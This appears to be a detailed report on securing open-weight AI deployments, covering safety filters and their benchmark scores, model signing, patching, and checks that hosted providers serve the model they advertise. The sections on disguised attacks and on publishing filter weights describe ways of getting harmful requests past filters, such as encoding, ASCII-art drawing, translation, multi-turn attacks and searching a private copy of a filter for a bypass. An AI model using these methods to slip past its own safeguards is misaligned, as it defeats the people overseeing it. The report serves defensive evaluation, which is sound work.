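Many filters sort text into a fixed list of harms, such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are free examples. OpenAI explains that traditional filters, such as those behind its moderation service, learn from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels. This makes them fast and cheap but hard to change. The insurer may want to stop its assistant from promising payment on claims that no employee has approved. No standard list of harms includes such promises, so the insurer would have to collect examples of them and retrain a traditional filter.

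OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 to avoid this retraining. It comes in two sizes, both fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models. The deployer gives it a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before giving a verdict. The insurer can change the rule by editing a sentence in the policy. The model labels text but doesn't block it, so the deployer has to decide "how, if at all, to use those conclusions", as OpenAI puts it.

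OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test that applied several policies at once. GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 43.2% with reasoning on. These scores look poor partly because an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy. A filter that was right 85% of the time on each of five independent policies would score about 44%.

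The same report says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of a product's total computing on safety reasoning. For biology and self-harm, it first runs a small, fast filter that flags anything possibly relevant, then uses the reasoning model only on the flagged content.

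Deployers should also be careful with the written reasoning, which OpenAI warns can contain made-up content, including rules that aren't in the policy. Because the filter is itself a language model, an attacker can also try to talk it into a wrong verdict. In one chat test, users tried to make the smaller model say a phrase that its instructions forbade, and it avoided the phrase only 51.2% of the time. This shows that the risk is real, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could change a verdict, because OpenAI doesn't intend the model for chat.

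Newer filters apply a policy without writing out any reasoning. Shieldstral, which the French developer Mistral released in August 2026, takes a yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and returns a probability. The deployer sets the probability at which the system blocks content. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says the filter runs on a single graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. However, the filter doesn't explain its results, and the deployer has to ask a separate question for each rule.

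A filter may also appear to follow a policy when it is applying what it learned in training. Ponak points out in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that such a filter can do well on a standard safety benchmark and then fail when a customer's rules differ from its built-in ones. The insurer could test for this by checking whether the filter enforces an unusual rule, such as a ban on mentioning the weather.

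Permission rules work differently because they don't interpret language. If the claims database returns only the logged-in customer's records, no wording can make the assistant fetch someone else's. Rules are therefore the best protection against the leak the insurer fears most. But they don't detect rude or misleading answers, and they permit any harmful action that looks like an allowed one. For example, an attacker who has stolen a customer's password would pass the ownership check.

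There is much less evidence about protecting agents than about filtering chat. François and colleagues list defences against prompt injection in agents among the main gaps in open safety tools, and Waibl and colleagues did not test agents.

### An independent comparison of filters

Many published comparisons of filters come from companies that sell them. For example, Waibl and two colleagues note that Guardrails AI ranks 24 systems and puts its own products at the top of most categories. The three do not sell filters themselves, and they worked with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris and had a grant from AISI.

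Their test of input checks used 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. The output test used 1,000 harmful answers and 300 harmless ones. They ran each test five times for most systems.

| Filter | How deployers get it | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful answers caught | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting (Alibaba) | Free weights | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.19 |
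| gpt-oss-120b, a general model (OpenAI) | Free weights | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.72 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | Free weights | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.19 |
| Lakera Guard, default setting (Lakera) | Hosted service | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | Free weights | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.51 |
| omni-moderation (OpenAI) | Free hosted service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.34 |
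| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Free weights | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 0.29 |
| Azure analyze-text (Microsoft) | Hosted service | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | Free weights | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.03 |

The best free filters did at least as well as the hosted services. But Qwen3Guard's lead depends on its strict setting, which counts text it labels "controversial" as harmful. On the loose setting, it would have caught 82.3% of the harmful prompts, fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard.

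Average scores also hide weaknesses that matter to particular deployers. The insurer cares about privacy, where Qwen3Guard caught 93% of harmful prompts, omni-moderation 46% and Azure's analyze-text 13%. The Azure tool caught at least 90% for hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, so it may not check for privacy violations. The Azure results come from a single run, and Waibl and colleagues treat them as indicative only.

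Such a test is hard to make fair. In the first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, far ahead of the other systems. A different Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts, and the researchers suspected that the small model recognised that model's style. After they had another model reword those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

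### Why false-alarm rates disagree

A filter that blocks none of 300 harmless test prompts could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 1.3%. At that rate, if the insurer's assistant received 10,000 harmless messages a day, the filter would block 130 of them. As with file scanning, most of the messages a filter blocks may be harmless when real attacks are rare.

The prompts were also easy to classify because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a rival filter, reports far worse results on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. There, gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the harmless items, while the rival filter flagged 9.8%. The rival filter's developers had a reason to choose tests that suited it, but the difference between roughly 0% and 18% or more is too large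 for that alone to explain. Harder or differently labelled items probably explain much of it.

Other studies support this. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged at most 0.25% of the items in each of five ordinary harmless datasets, and a mid-sized Qwen3Guard flagged at most 0.76%. Llama Guard did worse on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to trigger refusals, flagging 2.2% of them in *HE-Guardrail* (2026) and 5.4% in *SelfGrader* (2026).

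The last of these studies also tried Llama Guard as an output check, and the rate on OR-Bench fell to between 0.2% and 1.6%, depending on which model wrote the answers. A question about poisonous plants may sound suspicious alone, but the answer usually makes clear that it is about keeping a dog safe. A deployer that gets too many complaints about blocked questions could therefore relax the input check and rely more on the output check, as long as permission rules still control the assistant's actions.

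None of these datasets resembles an insurer's traffic. Policyholders routinely write about fires, injuries, thefts and deaths, and a filter trained to detect violence may wrongly flag their messages. The insurer should test a filter on a few thousand of its own past messages before letting it block anything.

### Disguised attacks and other languages

Attackers usually disguise their requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, for instance by putting the request in code or inside a story. Waibl and colleagues tested five dedicated attack detectors and 14 general models on four sets of jailbreaks and two sets of prompt injections. The table shows three results.

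| System | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests in a jailbreak's form flagged | Prompt injections caught | Harmless prompts in the injection sets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard, a free detector | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% |

Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests that the researchers had wrapped in the same disguises as the harmful ones. The researchers counted each flag as a mistake, but a security company could reasonably disagree, because few honest customers disguise a harmless question. Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of plain harmless prompts, which is more worrying for an ordinary deployer.

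General models judged these requests better than the dedicated detectors did, but more slowly. On these tests, gpt-oss-120b took 2.46 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.21 for Lakera Guard. The dedicated detectors did better on prompt injection, perhaps partly because the researchers had asked the general models to look for harm, not hidden instructions. Both injection sets have been public since 2023 or 2024, so some detectors may also have been trained on them.

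The researchers did not run Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard on the jailbreaks, so the high scores in the earlier table don't measure how well these filters handle disguised requests. *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 filters on prompts, reasoning and answers, found that encoding a request still hides it from many of them. Drawing the request in large letters made of keyboard characters, one of the oldest tricks, also still works. In Waibl and colleagues' test, the median system caught 11.6% of harmful prompts drawn this way. The two detectors that caught most of them also flagged at least 88% of harmless prompts drawn the same way.

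The benchmark also did not include attacks spread over several turns, which worked so well in Cisco's tests. *HE-Guardrail* cites research in which even filters that followed the whole session were still vulnerable to these attacks.

Translating a request into a less common language can also get it past a filter. When Waibl and colleagues translated the harmful requests into such languages, the median general model caught 80.2%, but the median dedicated detector caught 16.6%. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026) tested a large version of ShieldGemma on misinformation prompts in eight languages. The model flagged 6% of the prompts in English and none in Igbo. Since it missed nearly all the English prompts too, it is the wrong tool for misinformation in any language.

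Developers don't always test how well their filtering models apply a policy in different languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but only on general knowledge questions. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller model got 81.9% right in Spanish and 52.6% in Yoruba. How well it applies a policy in either language is unknown. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* lists 12 supported languages, most of them European. An insurer with customers who write in other languages would need to test the model in those languages itself.

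### What is free and what companies sell

A deployer can build the whole pipeline from free parts, including filters and toolkits that connect them to a model. Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed such tools for the AI Alliance, an industry and research group. They report that NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets a deployer program what an assistant may discuss and which steps a conversation must follow, and that Guardrails AI offers a Python framework for running input and output checks. Meta's CodeShield scans a model's output for insecure code.

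ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, gives away much of what surrounds a filter. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord formed this nonprofit, which launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. It has two main tools:

- **Osprey**, which Discord built and donated, applies rules to a stream of events and helps staff investigate patterns. It handles more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as Bluesky, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*. The insurer could use it to spot an account that asks about hundreds of different claims.
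- **Coop** puts flagged material in a queue for employees to review and records their decisions.

Through its Model Community, ROOST collects open filters from others, including gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, rather than developing its own. The community also shares well-written policies and advice. Free tools still need someone to install and maintain them. According to ROOST's roadmap, Coop is complicated to deploy, and as of May 2026 the organisation had not yet hired full-time engineers for its development team.

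Companies sell relief from that work. The current products differ in what they inspect.

| Product | What it inspects | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Prompts and answers, for harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injection | A hosted service with a free tier |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | Text, for harmful content | A hosted service |
| CoPE-B (Zentropi) | Content, against the customer's own policy | Free weights for text; a version that also handles other media for subscribers only |
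| PolicyLM (Musubi) | Text, against a fixed list of harms or the customer's own categories | An open model that the hosting company Baseten also runs for customers |

With a hosted filter, the insurer doesn't need its own chips to run it, and the vendor can update the filter for every customer at once when a new attack appears. Vendors can also write policies, supply dashboards and logs, and provide support if the filter starts blocking all users. For a small firm, these services may be worth much more than the filter, since the benchmark gives little reason to pay for better detection alone.

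A hosted filter has two drawbacks for a company that chose open weights to keep control. It sends policyholders' messages to another company, which defeats much of the purpose of running the model privately. The vendor can also change the filter without the customer noticing, so last month's test results may no longer apply. François and colleagues list protection from such unexpected updates as one advantage of open tools.

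### Should developers publish a filter's weights?

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, some researchers worried that it would help people get past filters. *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025) quotes David Krueger, a professor at the Quebec AI institute Mila, as saying that open weights "can help attackers as well as defenders". An attacker with the weights can run hundreds of thousands of prompts through a private copy until one gets through, and can use the filter's internal calculations to guide the search. The failed attempts don't appear in the deployer's logs. Prompts found this way sometimes work on closed systems too.

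Others think the benefits of open filters are greater. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepts some short-term harm but expects defences to become stronger once many people have studied them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that determined attackers will succeed anyway. He told Nolan that his group had accidentally found a method that got past every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. But he thinks open filters are still useful against less determined people.

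The benchmark results can't settle this dispute. Open filters scored as well as closed ones, but Waibl and colleagues left out attacks tailored to a particular model, which published weights make easier. The research on evading backdoor scanners supports Krueger's worry. Trager's point is a reason not to rely on secrecy, but it doesn't show that publishing a filter's weights adds no risk, because an attack that takes an expert a week is less of a threat than one that anybody can copy.

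Deployers can inspect an open filter, fine-tune it on their own examples, and keep the tuned version, the policy and the blocking threshold private. Meta recommends such fine-tuning for its Prompt Guard detector. The public copy that attackers can practise on would then differ somewhat from the deployed filter, although some attacks would probably still work on both. If permission rules also limit what the assistant can fetch, an attacker who gets past the filter gains much less.

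A separate objection comes from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who warned that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, it risks "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". Filters that accept a customer's own policy partly address this concern, as long as they follow that policy.

### Users who run the model without a filter

All of these checks run in the insurer's software, outside the model's weights. They protect the insurer and its customers because the insurer wants them there and controls all access to its assistant. Someone who runs the original DeepSeek model on their own machine can leave them out. Even if a developer packages a filter with the weights, the user can delete it or load the model with other software.

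A filter can still affect everyone who downloads a model if the developer applies it to the training data. Ponak says Mistral built Shieldstral partly to screen its fine-tuning data. However, a user with the weights can fine-tune the model again.

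## Provenance, patches and checks on hosted models

The insurer's tests and filters are useful only if it runs the model it tested. Someone could replace the file on the hub, an employee could load an old version, or a hosting company could serve a cheaper model under the same name. Deployers can check downloaded files with hashes and digital signatures. Customers of a hosting company never see the files, so they have to judge the model mainly from its answers.

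### Hashing, signing and verifying a model

A signature links a set of files to whoever published them. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how to make and check one with free tools from Sigstore, an open-source signing project:

1. The publisher runs every file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different number.
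2. The publisher lists the name and hash of every file in a manifest. The list covers the settings and other supporting files as well as the weights.
3. Signing software uses the publisher's private key to produce a signature for the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The deployer hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature with the matching public key.

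In Red Hat's example, a user signs a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, verifies it and then deletes a settings file. The next check fails, even though the weights haven't changed. Signing the whole list of files also prevents an attacker from mixing files from different versions, an attack that would work if each file had only its own signature.

Publishers who don't want to manage keys can log in to Sigstore with an existing account, such as one on GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that account and records the signing in a public log. The deployer has to know which account to expect, because anyone can validly sign their own files. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* therefore gives users the IBM address to check for.

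*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard format for these signatures. Staff at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA helped develop the format. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs every version of Granite 4.0, according to ITdaily's *IBM Launches Granite 4.0*. HiddenLayer lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs adopting the format.

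Signatures help only if someone checks them, and the software that downloads and starts models usually doesn't. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes checking at this stage as still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that can verify a model before the model starts, but the operator has to point it at the right files. Kliukovkin proposes building the check into the downloader of KServe, a widely used system for serving models. Hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate check afterwards, so speed is a poor reason to skip the check. Other software on the same machine could still alter the files after the check but before the model loads.

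### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key or account signed exactly these files, but not that the model is safe or accurate. If the software firm trained the claims model to approve any claim containing a secret phrase and then signed it, the signature would still be valid.

A signature also doesn't cover modified versions of a model. Even if DeepSeek signed its original weights, the insurer would need a second signature from the software firm for the fine-tuned model. The insurer would still have to take the firm's word that the model came from DeepSeek's weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every change requires new hashes and a new signature, and that one signature is inadequate when several organisations have contributed to a model.

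Quantised copies have the same problem, and many people who run models on their own machines use copies that third parties made. In principle, anyone could quantise the signed weights again and compare the result with the published copy. Debian, a version of Linux, has shown that rebuilding and comparing can work for ordinary software, with more than 96% of packages coming out identical in its continuous tests.

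Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for the information needed to do this in 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, most of them quantised. None recorded enough. The main gap was the build environment, such as the type of processor and the settings used to compile the quantising software. GGUF has no field for this, so a poor result was almost certain. The weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories.

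Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories. They matched one using only what the publisher had disclosed. After they specified the precision used for each part of the model and tried different compiler settings, they matched seven on one common type of processor. One of these settings controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. The tiny difference in the result can change which numbers the quantising software stores.

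Legitimate copies can therefore have different hashes, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. In Liu and Tsai's test, recalculating the calibration data from the same text changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers could easily prevent many of these mismatches by recording a few settings and supplying the exact calibration file.

A hosted model can match the original perfectly and still be unsafe, because attackers can design weights that behave normally until someone quantises them. The quantised copy would misbehave even if the original had a valid signature and the copy was faithful to it.

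### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a model. The table shows what one might contain for the insurer's claims model.

| Part | Example entry | How the insurer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The DeepSeek version and the hash of its weights | Find out whether a newly reported flaw might affect its copy |
| Data | The source of the insurance documents and how the firm cleaned them | Ask whether they contained personal details |
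| Code | The training and loading software, with version numbers | Compare the versions with lists of known vulnerabilities |
| Licences | MIT for the base model, plus any terms for the data and the new version | Check that it may use the model commercially |

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) argue that such a list should also be required to include the model's architecture and known weaknesses. They say AI bills of materials are still at an early stage in covering security information. One format, CycloneDX ML-BOM, already exists, and IBM has published machine-readable details of the Granite 4.0 models and their data. IBM's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* calls this a first step towards a full bill of materials.

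A signed bill shows who made the claims in it, but not whether they are true. If the software firm left out a dataset, the insurer would probably have no way to tell. The bill would still be useful when someone reports a flaw, because the insurer could search its records for the affected base model instead of asking every supplier.

### Why a model is hard to patch

When someone reports a flaw in ordinary software, the maintainer changes the faulty code and releases a new version. The flaw often gets a number in CVE, a public register of vulnerabilities. Customers' security scanners use that number to find machines that still run the old version.

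A flaw in a model's weights may not be confined to one part of them. Suppose a certain style of question makes the claims model reveal personal details from its training documents. The developer can train the model further, but some versions of the question may still reveal the details, and the training may change unrelated behaviour. Each deployer then has to retest the model. Blocking the question with a filter is faster but leaves the flaw in the weights.

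Derivatives make this harder. If DeepSeek fixed a flaw in its original model, the insurer's claims model would still have it, and DeepSeek might not know whom to warn. To fix the claims model, the software firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, someone would have to quantise the result, and the hosting company would have to install it. If the software firm had closed or lost interest, nobody would be responsible for the model.

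*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a team at Red Hat, proposed a system for handling reports of flaws in AI models. It warned that developers who give models away might have inadequate procedures for these reports or none at all. For security flaws, it recommended that developers accept confidential reports, obtain CVE numbers and publish notices in VEX, a format for telling customers whether a known flaw affects a product.

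They proposed a parallel system for "hazards", meaning unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose, such as biased decisions. A neutral committee would give each hazard a CFE ("common flaws and exposures") number, and a panel would settle disputes between developers and the people who reported problems. Deployers would learn from notices in a new format, HEX, whether a hazard affected their use of the model.

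The system would depend on fuller model cards, the documents that describe a model and its uses. A developer could state, for example, that a model has no protections and that prompt injection is out of scope. Such statements would make reports easier to judge, but they would also let a developer dismiss a serious weakness by declaring it out of scope.

Companies have since adopted some of the measures closest to ordinary software practice. IBM's machine-readable records resemble the fuller model cards, and its signatures make it easier to tell which version a report concerns. IBM also launched a bug bounty for Granite with HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. There is little sign that CFE numbers, HEX notices or the dispute panel are widely used. A deployer can therefore scan its machines for a vulnerable software library far more easily than for a model with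 a known behavioural flaw.

### Flaws in the software around the model

Attackers can also exploit the programs that load a model and serve its answers. Nguyen and colleagues studied how developers discuss such problems on Hugging Face and GitHub. They trained a classifier that found 312,868 security discussions among about 2.2 million posts. Only 320 of these, about 0.1%, had a link to a CVE number.

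That figure makes official reporting look worse than it is. In a manual check, about 13% of the posts the classifier picked out had nothing to do with security. The researchers also defined security broadly, and the most common problem in their sample was software that crashed or became unstable because its parts were incompatible. Many such faults would never qualify for a CVE number. Still, a company that watches only the CVE register will miss problems or hear about them late. When attackers added a hidden cryptocurrency miner to Ultralytics, a package for image models, developers used public discussions on GitHub to work out what had happened.

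The researchers then read 753 confirmed security posts and recorded each kind of problem and solution they found.

| Area | Problems recorded | Solutions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The solutions don't match the problems one for one, so the table doesn't show what share of problems developers solved. But the difference is large enough to suggest that developers have far fewer remedies for models and data than for software. For models, they mostly changed the prompt or filtered the output.

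Many of the software problems have familiar fixes, such as updating an old library or requiring a login. In one discussion, a developer warned that users of ComfyUI, a program for running image models, had exposed more than 1,000 copies to the internet by using a setting they didn't understand. A deployer who learns of this problem can fix it in minutes.

Some flaws arise because customers share a server. Serving software can store its processing of the start of one prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way, so the second answer begins sooner. One customer may be able to work out what another has written by sending carefully chosen prompts and timing the replies.

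*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of hosted models. One study tested 17 commercial services in late 2024 and detected this kind of storage at eight, seven of which shared it between customers. Another reconstructed other users' prompts piece by piece on two popular open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. A hosting company can prevent this by giving each customer separate storage, but it loses much of the saving. The insurer should ask whether a shared service does this before sending it claim details.

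Volunteer maintainers fix many of the software's flaws, and security firms and bounty hunters help to find them. Companies also sell supported versions of open-source software. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a large group of technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to fix and disclose vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's announcement names Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, as a source of digitally signed patches for open-source software, but gives no count of flaws fixed. Patches for serving software do not fix flaws in a model's weights.

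### Comparing a hosted model with a reference copy

A hosting company can save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a heavily quantised copy. It can also misconfigure the model by accident. The customer sees only text and can rarely detect these problems from a single answer.

Model equality testing looks for a difference across many answers. The customer sends a set of prompts to the hosting company several times and gives the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model. The test then measures how similar the answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. It calculates

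average similarity between two hosted answers + average similarity between two reference answers − 2 × average similarity between a hosted answer and a reference answer.

If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, the result should be close to zero. The customer concludes that the model or settings differ only if the result is larger than chance would normally produce.

In mid-2024, Zhou and colleagues used this test on 31 endpoints from nine companies, each endpoint being one company's hosted version of a Llama model. They report that the answers from 11 endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights, so the same model name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The differences don't necessarily mean that a company cheated, because quantisation or different settings can also change the answers.

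With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change. The test is much less useful if a company swaps the model for only some requests, because most answers still come from the correct model.

### Catching occasional substitution

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this kind of partial substitution. The customer needs a local copy of the advertised model and one answer to each of about 200 prompts.

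1. The local copy reads each answer and calculates how probable each token was. An improbable token counts as more surprising.
2. The test compares the total surprise with what the local copy would expect from its own answers: score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.
3. It adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, until the average score is near zero. This allows for honest companies that use different settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
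4. It counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than the local copy produces under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, the endpoint fails.

An answer from another model tends to stand out even after the adjustment. The table shows how often the test detected a simulated company that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but sent some ordinary requests to another model. The developers created this test case by mixing real answers from the substitute models with answers from a local copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

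| Substitute | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same model, so detection depends heavily on how the substitute runs as well as on which model it is. A company that used the substitute in the bottom row for a quarter of its answers would almost always pass.

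Across 26 endpoints that the developers considered honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. At that rate, an honest company would have a 58% chance of failing at least one of 12 independent monthly tests, so the insurer should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone. A test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip.

*API-TAIL* also reports that, in its main comparison, model equality testing never detected a swap when 10% of answers were swapped. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because model equality testing was built to compare whole sets of answers made with known settings, and here it had to catch a small share of swapped answers while accepting many honest configurations. The developers of the rival test ran this comparison.

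Quantisation is harder to detect because the weights are nearly the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examined a small Qwen model and found that a test's ability to tell a 4-bit copy from a 16-bit one depended on the prompts and the model. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found such tests unreliable against both quantised copies and partial substitution. Passing a test is therefore good evidence against a crude model swap but weak evidence about the model's exact numerical precision.

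These checks are easier when the weights are public. The customer can generate as many reference answers as it needs, try the settings that honest companies use, and calculate the exact probability of every token in a hosted answer. Outsiders can also repeat the test. The insurer could do the same with its fine-tuned claims model if it keeps a verified copy and has access to a machine that can run it.

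Customers of a closed model can compare today's answers with last month's, but a difference may only mean that the developer has updated the model. They can also compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares resellers with a trusted endpoint and tries to estimate which substitute model a reseller is using and for what share of requests. Customers still have to trust the reference endpoint.

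None of these tests can check whether the customer is billed correctly. Some models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens without seeing them. According to Zhou and colleagues, hidden tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation offers more direct evidence. The hosting company runs the model in a protected part of a chip, which is designed to stop even the company's own staff from reading or changing what is inside. The chip signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded. If that software also hashes the weights, the statement can include the hash, and the customer can compare it with the hash of the public file. For a quantised model, the hosting company would have to say exactly which copy it uses.

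On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the protected mode slowed most requests by less than 7%, so speed is no longer the main obstacle. The hosting company still has to switch it on and let customers check the statements. Researchers have also found ways to extract information from protected chips, for example by timing their operations. A correct statement about the weights also doesn't show that the serving software keeps customers' prompts separate.

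Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust the chip, but they are far too slow for a chat. One system can prove that a model with up to 13 billion parameters produced an answer, but each proof can take almost 15 minutes. With TOPLOC, a method that needs less computation, the hosting company publishes compact fingerprints of the model's activations, which someone with the same weights can check.

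These methods all need the hosting company's cooperation. Zhou and colleagues reviewed defences against dishonest hosting and found only one, model equality testing, that customers could use on their own to check which model they were getting. They also compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act, and found that none requires hosting companies to let customers verify the model or the number of tokens billed. For now, the insurer would have to negotiate that right in its contract.

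## Who pays, and how revenue depends on openness

Someone other than the insurer often pays for the scans, tests and filters that protect it. The table gives an example of each main way third-party providers cover their costs.

| Source of money | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Free tool with a paid version | Protect AI's ModelScan and Guardian | Companies that need more than the free tool offers |
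| Free scans that advertise paid products | JFrog's scans on Hugging Face | JFrog, in the hope of winning customers |
| Assessments for developers | Gray Swan's private tests | AI developers |
| Subscriptions for deployers | Zentropi's filter for images and other media | Deployers |
| Prize contests | Gray Swan's Arena | Sponsors, mostly AI developers |
| Grants | The BELLS-O comparison of filters | Britain's AI Security Institute |
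| Sale to a larger company | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks |

### How Protect AI turned a free scanner into a business

Protect AI started in 2022 and used several of these methods in turn. It released ModelScan as a free, open-source tool and ran it on more than 400,000 models on Hugging Face. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports that 3,354 of them used functions that can run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's scans at the time had not marked 1,347 of these (40%) as unsafe, mostly because the scans didn't cover the file formats involved. Protect AI concluded that Hugging Face's checks could give users a false sense of security.

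The article then advises individuals to run ModelScan, choose safer file formats and check where a model came from. But it argues that companies can't trust every employee to do this and need controls that an administrator enforces. It ends by introducing Guardian, a paid gateway that provides such controls.

Paying customers also got a more detailed analysis of suspicious files. The free tool, ModelScan, flags every Keras model with a Lambda layer, which can hold custom code, but Protect AI's commercial scanners could decode that code. In one model, the code contacted an outside server, downloaded a program and ran it. ModelScan users would have seen only that the model had a Lambda layer, as many harmless models do.

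ModelScan therefore gave Protect AI the evidence for its sales pitch and let potential customers try its technology for free. From October 2024, visitors to Hugging Face could also see Guardian's scan results for free. A company that wanted to enforce its own rules on every download still had a reason to buy the gateway.

Palo Alto Networks (2025), a large American security company, announced on April 28, 2025 that it would buy Protect AI, and completed the purchase on July 22. The companies did not disclose the price. Globes' *Palo Alto Networks confirms acquisition of Protect AI* estimates it at $650 million to $700 million, while Techzine's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI for more than $500 million* bases its figure on sources who spoke to the news site GeekWire.

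Protect AI had raised $108.5 million from investors, according to Techzine, so even a $500 million sale would be 4.6 times that amount. Investors will fund years of free scanning if they expect a sale like this. The price was small for the buyer, Palo Alto Networks, which had revenue of $9.22 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Letter from our Chair*. A price of $500 million to $700 million is between 5% and 8% of that revenue.

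Protect AI had itself announced the purchase of SydeLabs, another AI security company, in July 2024, according to CRN Asia's *Palo Alto Networks to acquire Protect AI for deeper push into AI-SPM*. Purchases like these let a company sell several kinds of protection together, but they leave customers with fewer independent suppliers.

### Developers pay more readily than deployers

Gray Swan earns money from the companies that train models. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). For some of this work, it runs private contests in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and may attack versions of a model that lack its usual guardrails.

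Gray Swan's public contests have sponsors. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes it announced in October 2026 for people who could hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in web pages, forum posts and similar material. Gray Swan also invites top performers to join tests for customers, so the contest helps it find staff for its commercial work.

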